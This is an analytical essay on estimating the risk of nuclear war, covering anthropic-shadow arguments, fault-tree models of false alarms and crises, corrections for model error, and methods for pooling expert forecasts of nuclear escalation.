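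Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) finds the same cancellation on an imaginary planet where a catastrophe may turn the sky green but kills nobody. The inhabitants can ignore the colour of the sky and count catastrophes. To show that death makes no difference, Crisford uses Russian roulette with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks a gun at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If surviving were no evidence of which gun the player had picked, there would be no reason to keep it rather than switch for a second round. But the chance of surviving both rounds is about 50 per cent for players who plan to keep the same gun and about one in 1,000 for those who plan to switch.

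Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) examined a subtler form of this issue in a study of natural extinction risk. Humanity has lasted about 200,000 years, which favours an annual risk of one in 100 million over one in 14,000 by roughly a million to one. The researchers worried that people can study their past only after surviving for a long time, and tested a correction for this. Thomas shows that the correction would remove all the evidence if people had only just become able to study their past. The correction takes for granted that humans survived long enough to become observers, but that survival is itself evidence of low risk. When Thomas includes this evidence, the original figures return.

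### Two ways of sampling observers

Anthropic reasoning has two leading rules for drawing conclusions from one's own existence. The self-sampling assumption tells people to weigh each possible world by its prior probability, then treat themselves as equally likely to be any observer in it. The self-indication assumption also weights each world in proportion to its number of observers. Jessica Taylor's *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023) shows that neither rule supports the anthropic shadow, although self-sampling might seem more favourable to it because it doesn't favour populous worlds from the start.

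In a simplified version of Taylor's example, the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The Cold War had a 99 per cent chance of causing extinction in a dangerous world and a 10 per cent chance in a safe one. In either world, a billion people live before the Cold War, and another billion live after it if humanity survives.

| World | Prior probability | People in total | Living after the Cold War, self-sampling | Living after the Cold War, self-indication |
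|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, extinct | 49.5% | 1 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous, survives | 0.5% | 2 billion | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| Safe, extinct | 5% | 1 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, survives | 45% | 2 billion | 22.5% | 30.9% |

The last two columns give the chance of being in each world and living after the Cold War. Self-sampling halves the surviving worlds' prior probabilities of 0.5 per cent and 45 per cent, because half the people in each of those worlds live after the Cold War. Self-indication first doubles the weight of the surviving worlds, because they have twice as many people, and then rescales the weights of all the worlds to add up to 100 per cent. Before taking their place in history into account, people who use self-sampling give the dangerous possibility a 50 per cent chance, and those who use self-indication give it about 35 per cent. Once they learn that they live after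 the Cold War, both groups favour the safe possibility by 90 to 1. The rules agree because the two worlds that are still possible have equal populations, so weighting by population doesn't change the ratio between them.

The rules disagree when the remaining worlds differ in size. If the safe world goes on to have nine billion more people, those of us in the second billion would be a smaller fraction of its population, so self-sampling would favour safety by only about 16 to 1, while self-indication would still favour it by 90 to 1. This is the doomsday argument, which holds that people should expect a short future because they would otherwise be surprisingly early in history. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) confirms that the argument cancels completely for people who consider themselves randomly chosen among all the observers who might exist. Someone who accepts the argument has a reason for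 pessimism about the future, but that reason is separate from the claim that the past record is biased.

Thomas avoids choosing between the rules by holding that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. This principle is contested, as Thomas acknowledges, but without it, someone estimating the bias of a coin would have to ask how each toss might affect the future population.

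### The best remaining defence

Crisford could make the anthropic shadow argument work by also assuming that there are a great many inhabited planets and that people must consider themselves a random draw only from observers at the same point in their planet's history.

If the odds in Taylor's example applied to 1,000 planets, either all dangerous or all safe, about ten would survive their Cold War in the dangerous case and about 900 in the safe case. Under self-sampling, someone who counts only people living after the Cold War was certain to find that their planet had survived in either case. For this person, survival is no evidence about whether the planets are dangerous, an effect called the full anthropic shadow, and the chance that they are dangerous stays at 50 per cent.

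The result depends heavily on leaving out everyone who lived before the Cold War. If they are counted, about 1 per cent of observers on the dangerous planets live after it, compared with 47 per cent on the safe ones. Survival then favours being on a safe planet by about 48 to 1. Under the self-indication assumption, the ratio is 90 to 1 even without the earlier people, because the safe planets have 90 times as many survivors. Crisford recalls that Bostrom himself rejected the doomsday argument because its conclusion changes with the choice of observers, and the anthropic shadow argument fails by the same standard. It is also unclear what "the same point in history" would mean on a planet that developed differently from ours.

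Turchin (2022) suggests in *A Pin and a Balloon* that the sample should exclude earlier people because observers qualified to think about these risks appeared only about 50 years ago. Turchin also argues that self-indication can't remove a danger shared by every habitable planet. If something sterilised all Earth-like planets every 100 million years on average, no observers could live anywhere safer, and all of them would exist by luck.

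That last point is sound only if there is independent evidence that the danger is universal. An analyst with strong physical evidence of a high rate should keep believing in it after a record with no catastrophe, just as someone who has inspected a coin and found it fair may still think so after a run of tails. As long as a safe world remains possible, survival is still evidence for it. The 50-year cut-off is harder to defend, because people who lived earlier were still observers, and their history would have gone differently in a world that was about to end.

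In *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology*, Reed defends a similar conclusion by analogy with an argument for God's existence that starts from physical constants that seem finely tuned to allow life. A common reply is that if many universes exist, some will allow life by chance, and observers will find themselves in one of those. Reed argues that anyone who accepts this reply should not infer from the absence of a global nuclear catastrophe that the past risk was low. The comparison shows that with enough worlds, someone will survive even a very dangerous Cold War. But in the example of 1,000 planets, survivors could still infer that they were probably on a safe one unless they restricted the sample in the way Crisford describes.

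### Nuclear war would leave survivors

The anthropic shadow has little bearing on nuclear war, even if it matters for vacuum decay, because most estimates suggest that many people would survive a nuclear war. One of the gravest estimates, from a 2022 study led by the climate scientist Lili Xia, is that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Even then, well over a billion people would be left to look back on the war, so Q, the chance that it leaves any observers, is close to 1.

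Suppose, generously to the objection, that a catastrophe would leave only 30 per cent of people alive. If P is the true probability of catastrophe and Q is the share of people left alive, the ratio of P to the probability survivors observe is (1 − P + PQ)/Q. This can never exceed 1/Q, which is about 3.3 when Q is 30 per cent. Someone who rejected every reply above would therefore raise the Jeffreys estimate for 81 years without a catastrophe from 0.6 to at most about 2 per cent a year. The correction for a single nuclear weapon used on a battlefield would be almost zero. The attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki are in the historical record, which includes accounts from survivors.

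A New Zealander can also take the place of Jill the Martian, because someone in a country unlikely to be bombed could have survived and recorded a war between the superpowers in 1962. If that person can treat the years without such a war as evidence of lower risk, then by the argument about Jack and Jill, people in Washington and Moscow can too.

Anthropic reasoning can even support the opposite conclusion if a nuclear war would leave survivors. Taylor credits Michael Vassar with the argument that people would probably rebuild after such a war, so a dangerous world would contain many observers who live after one. If we were a random draw from that world's observers, we might well expect to find mass nuclear deaths in our past. We don't, which is further evidence that our world is not so dangerous. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people would be born after the war.

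A defender could reply that the relevant observers are people who study nuclear risk, many of whom live in cities that would be targets. If a war left only a tenth of them, the correction could be as large as tenfold. But this argument again depends on restricting the sample, and the survivors of a nuclear war would have more reason than anyone today to study how it happened.

### Looking for a surplus of near misses

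Turchin proposes estimating the strength of the anthropic shadow from the frequency of near misses. The idea is that a dangerous world produces both near misses and catastrophes, but its survivors can see only the near misses. Selection should therefore leave a surplus of near misses relative to catastrophes.

A large number of near misses is not enough to show that survival has biased the record. Suppose dangerous incidents arrive at random at a steady rate, and each has the same independent chance of ending in extinction. The number of near misses is then statistically independent of the number of extinctions, so survivors should expect as many near misses as the underlying rate implies, even though their record contains no extinctions.

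The test therefore needs a separate estimate of how often such incidents end in catastrophe. If the chance was 25 per cent each time, the 13 near misses in the Chatham House study would imply about four nuclear wars, and there have been none. The gap could be due to selection, luck, or a chance of escalation well below 25 per cent, which the earlier check on near-miss estimates already suggested. Nobody has measured the failure rate of officers deciding whether to fire, so the count of near misses is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

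The severity of the missing events is more informative. Selection can hide only events that would have left no observers. It can't hide a bomb that explodes by accident, or a nuclear exchange that stops after a few strikes. A 25 per cent chance of escalation implies about four wars. If half of them had stayed that small, the chance of having none of the small ones on record would be about 11 per cent. This is modest evidence against the view that the chance was 25 per cent and selection hid the catastrophes, and it depends on the assumption that half the wars would have stayed small. A lower chance of escalation explains the absence of both small and large nuclear wars.

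Observer selection cannot explain the record of accidents with the weapons themselves, because almost everyone in the world would have survived an accidental nuclear explosion. The US government has acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, including the crashes at Goldsboro and Thule, and none produced a nuclear explosion. This puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of a nuclear explosion at about 9 per cent per accident. Secrecy may have kept some accidents off the list, but a nuclear explosion would have been much harder to conceal than a crash, so counting any hidden accidents would probably lower the bound.

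## Models that break the path to nuclear war into steps

Near misses show how events can start to move towards nuclear war, but none since 1945 has led to one. Reactor engineers faced a similar gap in their records, so they divided the path to disaster into an accident chain, a sequence of steps each with its own conditional probability. They could measure how often the early steps occurred, and they estimated the later ones using judgement or data from similar equipment.

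### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works backwards from the disaster to the combinations of failures that could produce it, while an event tree works forwards from a first mishap through everything that might follow. The National Academies trace the use of both in nuclear engineering to WASH-1400, the 1975 American reactor study.

When several things must all go wrong, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. If any one of several failures is enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate when they are small. Suppose a country has two serious false alarms a year, officers pass one in 50 to the president, and the president would launch in response to one in 100 of those. Mistaken launches then happen at a rate of 2 × 1/50 × 1/100, or 0.04 per cent a year. If a rogue officer might also launch without permission, at a rate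 of 0.01 per cent a year, the total is 0.05 per cent a year.

In 2008 Hellman built a chain of this kind, running from an event that could start a crisis between Washington and Moscow, to a crisis as grave as the Cuban missile crisis, to the use of one nuclear weapon, to full-scale war. He counted three possible initiating events in 50 years, one of which had become a grave crisis, so he put the chance of such a crisis at about 2 per cent a year. The last two steps have never happened, so he gave them ranges, which account for all the spread in his estimate. Baum and colleagues report these ranges as 10 to 50 per cent each, which puts the chance of full-scale war at 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year. Hellman recalls a range of 1 to 50 per cent for the first use of a weapon, which lowers the bottom figure to 0.002 per cent a year.

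Related events can supply some evidence about those steps. Hellman suggests looking at how often deterrence failed before nuclear weapons existed, as it did in 1914, and how often war games have ended in nuclear war. The 1914 comparison is weak because no leader then expected nuclear retaliation. Analysts can also ask experts to estimate the probability of each step.

### Hellman's bounds

Hellman later dropped the initiating events and counted only major crises, because a model with fewer parameters leaves less room for error and unconscious bias. He also stopped choosing cautious figures to avoid seeming alarmist. His estimate of 1 per cent a year comes from an argument about limits:

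1. The annual risk is probably below 10 per cent, because 66 years had passed since 1955 without any use of nuclear weapons in war.
2. It is probably above 0.1 per cent. A risk that low would mean that present policies could continue for about a thousand years before civilisation was in serious danger. There had been one crisis like Cuba in 66 years, so a thousand years would bring about 15, and he thinks at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war.
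3. The order of magnitude between those limits is 1 per cent, which for him covers anything from a third of a per cent to 3 per cent.

The upper limit holds because the record so far, with no nuclear war, rules out a constant 10 per cent a year. The lower limit depends on how dangerous a crisis like Cuba is, and the participants disagreed about that. With one such crisis in 66 years, Kennedy's odds of war, between one in three and one in two, give 0.5 to 0.8 per cent a year. Bundy's one in a hundred gives 0.015 per cent, well below the supposed minimum. Over 15 such crises, war is almost certain on Kennedy's odds but has only a 14 per cent chance on Bundy's. For war to be more likely than not over those 15, each crisis needs at least a 4.5 per cent chance of causing one. That figure is a judgement, because nobody has observed such a crisis lead to nuclear war, though many people who have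 read about October 1962 would accept it.

The frequency of crises is uncertain too. One event in 66 years is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with anything from one crisis every 12 years to one every 2,600. The limits also don't justify the final step to 1 per cent, because they allow a risk of 0.2 per cent or 4 per cent, both outside the range that Hellman gives. The National Academies describe this way of narrowing a range as intuitive, open to the usual problems of expert judgement and not yet widely tested.

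Hellman knows that the risk is far from constant. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of the risk in those 66 years. He uses a constant rate because nobody can predict when the next such month will come.

### False alarms from 1977 to 1983

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied a single route in much more detail. In it, the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what its leaders believe is a counterattack. Their fault tree follows American procedure, and they assume that Russia's is similar:

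1. One sensor system indicates a possible attack, and officers investigate.
2. If a different kind of sensor seems to confirm it, such as a radar after a satellite, the officers hold a threat assessment conference.
3. If they have high confidence in the warning, they brief the president, who must decide whether to launch before the attack could disrupt a response.

In a crisis, a single alarm that officers cannot explain in time may be enough to reach the president, so the tree has separate branches for crises and calm periods. It also separates ordinary false alarms from a terrorist nuclear explosion that looks like an attack by the other country, though the terrorist branches added little.

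Barrett and colleagues took the rates for the early steps from American records for 1977 to 1983. There were between 43 and 255 first-stage alarms a year. Two alarms a year reached the threat assessment stage in three of the seven years, and none did in the other four. Barrett and colleagues knew of no American alarm that had reached the president for a decision. They counted one Russian case, from January 1995, when radar operators took a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible submarine missile and President Boris Yeltsin had to consider a response.

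How long a leader has to decide matters a great deal. In the model, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average time officers need to explain one, about three and a half minutes. In a crisis, a Russian leader might have 16 minutes to decide about a missile launched from American soil, and only 1 per cent of false alarms would still be unexplained by then. For a missile launched from a submarine close to the coast, there would be almost no time, so nearly all false alarms would still be unexplained.

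The last step is the leader's decision, for which there is almost no evidence. *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) lists separate launch probabilities for calm periods and crises. For calm periods, the researchers started from a uniform prior and updated it on Yeltsin's decision not to launch, which gives an average launch probability of one in three. For crises they had no cases to update on, so they kept the uniform prior, which amounts to assuming that a leader who receives such a warning in a crisis will launch half the time.

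Barrett and colleagues' median estimate was 0.9 per cent a year and their mean was 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.02 to 7 per cent. When they assumed that no leader would believe an alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3 per cent and the mean to 1 per cent.

These figures look high. On the paper's assumptions, a crisis begins in about 2.7 per cent of years, so if all the danger falls in crises and averages 1 per cent a year, false alarms alone turn more than a third of crises into war. Kennedy was about that pessimistic about all causes combined. The result depends largely on the assumed launch probability, and halving that probability would halve the result.

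Barrett and colleagues checked their estimate against the 37 years without a nuclear war from 1975 to 2012, which rule out an annual risk above 8 per cent, but they did not use those years to update it. A gamma distribution, a standard curve for uncertain rates, can nearly match the mean and median of their result. Updating that distribution on the 37 years lowers the mean from 2 to about 0.8 per cent and the median from 0.9 to about 0.4 per cent. The right correction is probably smaller, because their model already uses part of the same historical record.

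Other errors could make the estimate too high or too low. The alarm data were 30 years old when the paper appeared, because the American warning command had stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. The researchers thought some of their inputs were probably too high, but that the total might still be too low because the tree leaves out many ways for the system to fail.

### Lundgren's three paths

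In *What Are the Odds*, Lundgren estimated how likely nuclear war had been over the 66 years after 1945. He added up the probabilities of three paths to war, updating each to account for the fact that no nuclear war had occurred.

For crises, he averaged Bundy's figure with the midpoint of Kennedy's, which gave the Cuban crisis a 21 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war. He then accounted for the fact that neither side had made a major attack, and he treated all the other Cold War crises together as equal to a second Cuban crisis. The estimate fell to 7.5 per cent per crisis, or about 13 per cent for the Cold War as a whole.

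For accidents and false alarms, he weighted each known or presumed mishap by how easily someone could have mistaken it for an attack. The weights totalled 100 units of risk, and one mishap was actually mistaken for an attack. In his model, this path had a 44 per cent chance of leading to war, partly because a crisis could have occurred in the later Cold War, when both sides were under pressure to launch on warning.

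For conventional war, he began with the rate of wars among most of the great powers before 1945, about 2.5 per cent a year. He assumed that nuclear deterrence had prevented some such wars and that 65 per cent of the rest would have become nuclear, which gave 19 per cent.

The chance of avoiding war on all three paths was 0.87 × 0.56 × 0.81, or 39 per cent, so the chance of a nuclear war was 61 per cent. This estimate covers ways history might have gone, including some with more crises than there were. Counting only the crises and mishaps that did occur, Lundgren gets 44 per cent.

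The one mistake among the 100 units is Petrov's false alarm of 1983. Lundgren treats it as a failure of the Soviet command system that Petrov happened to correct by breaking the rules. If Petrov was doing his job, there was no mistake to count. Without the incident, the risk from the mishaps that occurred falls from 35 to 15 per cent, and the total falls from 44 to about 27 per cent. Accounts of that night differ, so a large part of the estimate depends on how to classify one poorly documented decision.

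Lundgren also halved or doubled ten of his main assumptions. The total was 16 per cent with all ten at their optimistic values and 95 per cent with all ten at their pessimistic values. He argues that such a range is a reason for more research, and that readers should not simply pick the end they prefer.

A total chance above 50 per cent over 66 years is close to 1 per cent a year, though it sounds much worse. The table converts the estimates to annual figures.

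| Model | What it covers | Central estimate per year | Range per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Major nuclear war from any cause | 1% | 0.3–3% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war caused by a false alarm | 0.9% (median) | 0.02–7% |
| *What Are the Odds* | War through crises, mishaps or conventional war | 1.4% | 0.3–4% |

The agreement between the estimates is weaker support than it seems, because the models share inputs. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman's 2008 paper, and Lundgren took the Kennedy and Bundy figures from the same paper. The estimates also cover different risks. If false alarms between two countries contribute 0.9 per cent a year, the risk from all causes must be higher.

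### Fourteen scenarios and no total

Baum and colleagues tried to list every route. They ended up with 14 scenarios on two main branches.

One branch covers a state that knows it is not under nuclear attack and strikes first anyway. It has six scenarios, because escalation can start from a conventional war that the state is fighting itself, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting, and in each case can be intentional or inadvertent. The other branch covers leaders who wrongly believe that a nuclear attack has begun. Four of its eight scenarios involve a real explosion: an unauthorised detonation, a terrorist group's home-made bomb, an accident at home or an accident abroad. The other four are false alarms caused by a military exercise, a non-military event such as a rocket launch, human error or faulty equipment.

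The annual rate of nuclear war is the sum of the rates for the two branches. For each branch, the analyst multiplies the rate of dangerous events by the chance that one of them leads to a nuclear strike. Baum and colleagues don't fill in the numbers, because that would take "considerable guesswork" and the result would probably be badly wrong. They point out that deterrence debates have concentrated on the three scenarios of intentional escalation, while the other 11 all involve some kind of mistake. This is a useful warning about neglected routes, but the number of scenarios doesn't show which are likely, since a single intentional route could carry more risk than all 11 of the others together.

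Their caution also avoids a statistical error. An analyst could give each of the 14 scenarios its own Jeffreys estimate from 81 years without a war, which is 0.6 per cent a year. The estimates would add up to about 8.5 per cent, far above the 3.7 per cent bound from the same 81 years, because the 14 priors in effect add seven imaginary wars to the record. Anyone who uses such priors in a detailed tree needs to check the total against the record.

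### Missing paths, linked failures and opponents who react

A tree can only include routes that somebody has thought of. In their 2024 follow-up, the National Academies say a reliable analysis needs a description of the possible paths that is "in principle complete". We can't be certain that any list of routes to nuclear war meets that standard. Lundgren openly leaves out a deranged leader, a surprise attack in peacetime and terrorists with a nuclear weapon.

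Multiplying probabilities as if failures were independent can also understate the risk when they share a cause. On 24 November 1961, the US Strategic Air Command lost contact with both its early-warning radar in Greenland and the air defence headquarters. Losing both at once looked like the start of an attack, so commanders ordered bomber crews to prepare for take-off. Baum and colleagues report that a single failed switch in Colorado had cut both lines, because the telephone company had not built the required back-up circuits. Suppose each line was down for one hour in a thousand. If the failures were independent, both lines would be down together for about one hour every 114 years. If a shared switch caused every failure, they would be down together for about nine hours every year.

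The method is harder to apply to human opponents than to reactors. An attacker may respond to stronger defenses at one target by switching to a weaker one, whereas a pump doesn't become more likely to fail because an engineer strengthened the valve next to it. Scouras, in *Reflections*, considers the method far less mature where people adapt to one another and nobody can list their possible actions in advance. He cites the US Department of Homeland Security's elaborate assessment of bioterrorism risk, which a National Academy of Sciences report criticized as fundamentally flawed.

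States even manipulate these probabilities. Hellman quotes a 1995 report by the US command responsible for nuclear forces, which recommended that some parts of the government appear potentially "out of control" to keep adversaries afraid. A model that treats the chance of a rash launch as a fixed property of the system leaves out leaders' use of that chance as a threat.

### Comparing ways to reduce the risk

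Scouras accepts that these models cannot settle how likely nuclear war is, but defends them because analysts have to define the outcome they mean and write down each path to it, which shows them where they disagree. He also thinks that a very wide range is a useful result. Many officials assume that the risk of a global nuclear war is low, and a range from low to high shows that they don't know this.

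The models are most useful for comparing policies. Barrett and colleagues estimated the effect of both countries keeping their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to check a warning. The median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year, or to 0.5 per cent if only one country did it. The guess about how often leaders would launch affects the estimates with and without the change in much the same way, so it matters less to the comparison than to the absolute risk.

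Comparisons still depend on the structure of the model. The same paper finds that keeping both countries' forces at a lower state of alert half the time would cut the risk roughly in half. This result follows directly from its assumption that a false alarm cannot cause a launch while forces are at lowered alert. The researchers also warn about how states might react. For example, a state might promise to keep its submarines away and then use the other side's trust to launch a surprise attack from close range.

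### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A model can give a very small probability of disaster and still leave a much larger one, because the model may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument for the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

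A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the total probability of catastrophe is about a thousand times the reported one.

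Serious flaws are common enough to matter. The retraction rate for biomedical papers is between one in a thousand and one in a hundred after adjusting for how closely journals are scrutinised, according to a study that Ord and colleagues cite. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. A safety analysis for an American particle collider used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of a planet-destroying reaction below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent.

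The weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw in the argument does not make the activity dangerous, and Ord and colleagues admit that this term is usually the hardest to estimate. If the catastrophe had a one in a million chance given a flaw, the reported one in a billion would only double. They answer the worry that some doubt always remains by arguing that independent arguments reduce it, since all of them would have to fail together. They also argue that even someone who thinks their paper is 90 per cent likely to be wrong should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

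The correction matters most for very low estimates. It hardly changes estimates near 1 per cent a year, where a flaw in the model could as easily mean that the true figure is lower. Suppose an analyst multiplies a series of small probabilities and puts the risk of nuclear war at one in a million a year. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has missed a path with a risk of 1 per cent a year, that possibility alone adds a risk of one in 10,000 a year, a hundred times the calculated figure.

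## Expert forecasts of nuclear escalation

Nobody has observed the final steps in the accident chains that could lead to nuclear war, such as a leader's decision to launch on a false warning. Analysts therefore ask experts to estimate the probability of such a step or of the whole chain. Expert elicitation follows a set procedure so that the answers depend as little as possible on how people interpreted the question or who spoke first.

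### From a question to a pooled figure

The organisers first write an exact question that names the event, the deadline and any condition. Forecasters answer with a number because words are too vague. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a 30 per cent chance of success. They told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) recount this episode in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* and cite a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

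Many specialists have never worked with probabilities, so the organisers usually train them first. They then answer alone, which stops them from copying a senior colleague. Most procedures also let them discuss their reasons and revise their answers. If they are shown each other's numbers, they can see where they disagree, but their answers may also converge without anyone having been persuaded.

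The last stage is to pool the answers, and the pooling method matters a great deal when they are far apart. At the start of October 2022, Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group with a strong record in online tournaments, asked seven forecasters to estimate the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month. They answered 0.1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 9 and 27 per cent.

| Way of pooling | Result |
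|---|---|
| Mean | 8.2% |
| Median | 7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, without the highest and lowest answers | 5.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds, all seven answers | 4.0% |

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). To combine n forecasts using the geometric mean of their odds, an analyst multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. When probabilities are small, changing one forecast from 1 to 0.1 per cent lowers the result by about the same factor as changing it from 1 to 10 per cent raises it, so one very low answer can lower the result a lot. The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. The mean depends mostly on the high answers.

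Samotsvety published the 5.3 per cent figure and regards the geometric mean of odds as best practice. There is a reasonable case for the arithmetic mean when the event is a disaster. If each of the seven forecasters is equally likely to be right, the one who answered 27 per cent adds almost 4 percentage points to the risk, whatever the others think. The choice of method also changes the result for Luisa Rodriguez's 2019 collection of forecasts, which gives a 0.38 per cent annual chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia by the arithmetic mean, but 0.13 per cent by the geometric mean of odds.

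### Weighting experts by test questions

All these methods count every expert equally. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed one that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions:

1. Each expert answers questions from the field to which the organisers know the answers, or soon will. For each quantity the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, with a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance that the true value lies below them.
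2. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5 per cent of the true values will fall below the low figure, 45 per cent between the low and middle, 45 per cent between the middle and high, and 5 per cent above the high figure. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, stray at least this far from that pattern.
3. An information score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be safe by giving very wide ones.
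4. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The pooled answer is the weighted average.

Suppose two experts answer 20 test questions. For the first, the true values fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 into the four intervals, which matches the expected pattern and gives a calibration score of 1. For the second, they fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, so half of them lie outside ranges that should have held 90 per cent. The test statistic is 2N × Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions and s and p are the observed and expected shares in each interval. For the second expert it is 20.4, and comparing it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom gives a score of about 0.0001. The second expert's narrower ranges could hardly make up for such a low score, so the first expert's answers would determine almost the whole result.

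The method needs test questions that resemble the real one. Organisers could test nuclear specialists on missile launches or border clashes, but they have no set of nuclear attacks to ask about. Williams and colleagues tried reciprocal scoring instead, in which participants predict what the other experts will answer. The third of experts who were worst at predicting the median forecast of a nuclear catastrophe put its chance at a median of 25 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the best third. This gap does not show that the higher estimates are wrong. People tend to assume that others share their views, so an expert with an unusually high estimate will tend to predict the median badly even if the estimate is right.

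### Three workshops on escalation

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment held three one-day workshops in 2024, first on North Korea, then Russia, then China, to find out how much specialists agree about escalation. The 36 participants included nuclear policy experts, country specialists and expert forecasters. Two attended more than one workshop.

Each workshop considered four hypothetical crises set in 2029, all beginning with 25 deaths. In one, the United States prepares to station nuclear warheads in South Korea. North Korea fires at allied aircraft, the allies destroy the missile battery, and North Korea then attacks the air base where the warheads are to be stationed. Participants estimated how likely each crisis was to move from one threshold to another.

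| Threshold | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The initial crisis |
| 1 | 100 more people die |
| 2 | The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert |
| 3 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region |
| 4 | The United States uses a nuclear weapon |
| 5 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state |

Each participant had to give five conditional probabilities, one for each move to the next threshold. They could also give as many as ten more for moves that skip thresholds, such as a jump from an alert straight to an attack on a US state. They wrote down their probabilities privately and discussed only their reasons. Multiplying the probabilities along each of the 16 paths to threshold 5 and adding the products gives the chance of what the study treats as all-out war.

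If each of the five steps has a 10 per cent chance and none can be skipped, the chance of all-out war is one in 100,000. Adding a one in 10,000 chance of jumping straight from the initial crisis to threshold 5 makes all-out war eleven times as likely.

The participants' estimates differed enormously. For one of the China crises, their probabilities of all-out war ranged from about one in eleven to about one in 10^21, a span of twenty orders of magnitude. The differences between crises and between adversaries were far from statistically significant, so the study can't show whether a crisis with North Korea is more dangerous than one with China.

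The Carnegie researchers attribute the spread to real disagreement about escalation rather than to the method. This is probably only partly right, because multiplying the steps together magnifies every difference. Two people who differ by a factor of ten at each of five steps end up a factor of 100,000 apart. Some participants were also still struggling with conditional probabilities after the training. The researchers doubt that the difference between one in 10^10 and one in 10^15 means anything, since both amount to "this won't happen". But a gap between 10 per cent and 1 per cent at a single step is a real disagreement, and the answers contained many such gaps.

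Most participants stressed in discussion that the course of a crisis is hard to foresee, but their estimates implied much more confidence. On average, each person assigned 70 to 75 per cent of the risk of all-out war to a single path, whereas 16 equally likely paths would have had about 6 per cent each. For every crisis, the group named between five and eight different paths as the most likely. In one North Korean crisis, one participant was almost certain that any all-out war would follow directly from the initial crisis, while another was certain that it would pass through every threshold in turn. Participants may have favoured the step-by-step path partly because the form made jumps optional.

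In about two-thirds of the answers, participants were optimistic that escalation could be controlled after the first use of a nuclear weapon. They thought a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first use and least likely to reach a US state. Participants disagreed about whether the original dispute would still matter after the first use. One expected the four North Korean crises to develop differently until then and identically afterwards, while another expected nearly the opposite. Participants' expertise made no difference to how likely they thought escalation was.

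### Which step to reduce

The researchers also used the workshop figures to calculate which step is most worth making less likely. For each conditional probability, they calculated the percentage fall in the chance of all-out war when that probability falls by 1 per cent of its value. If crises could cross only one threshold at a time, every step would score 1, because cutting any factor in a product by 1 per cent cuts the product by 1 per cent. The scores differ because crises can skip thresholds, so each step's score equals the share of the all-out risk that passes through it.

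The top three steps scored highest on average: from US nuclear use to an attack on a US state, from the adversary's regional use to US use, and from an alert to regional use. The score does not reflect how hard a step is to influence. The organisers told participants which step scored highest on their own figures and asked for one practical way to make it less likely. Participants often struggled to answer, especially for the steps after first use. Most of them recommended measures they would probably have proposed before the exercise, such as hotlines.

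The researchers see a better opportunity in a lower step, from the initial crisis straight to a nuclear alert, which also scored fairly well. Participants estimated that if an adversary alerted its nuclear forces, there was a 40 to 45 per cent chance that fewer than 100 people would have died by then. Nuclear alerts, unlike nuclear exchanges, have happened several times, so governments have some experience of what causes them.

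### A nuclear catastrophe by 2045

Williams and colleagues put a broader question to many more people. In the spring of 2024, 110 experts, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public estimated the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons will have killed more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

| Group | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% |
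| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1–35% |

Spread over about 21 years, the experts' median forecast comes to 0.24 per cent a year and the superforecasters' to 0.05 per cent. Hellman's estimate of 1 per cent a year for a major nuclear war would give about 19 per cent by 2045, higher than at least three-quarters of the experts' answers.

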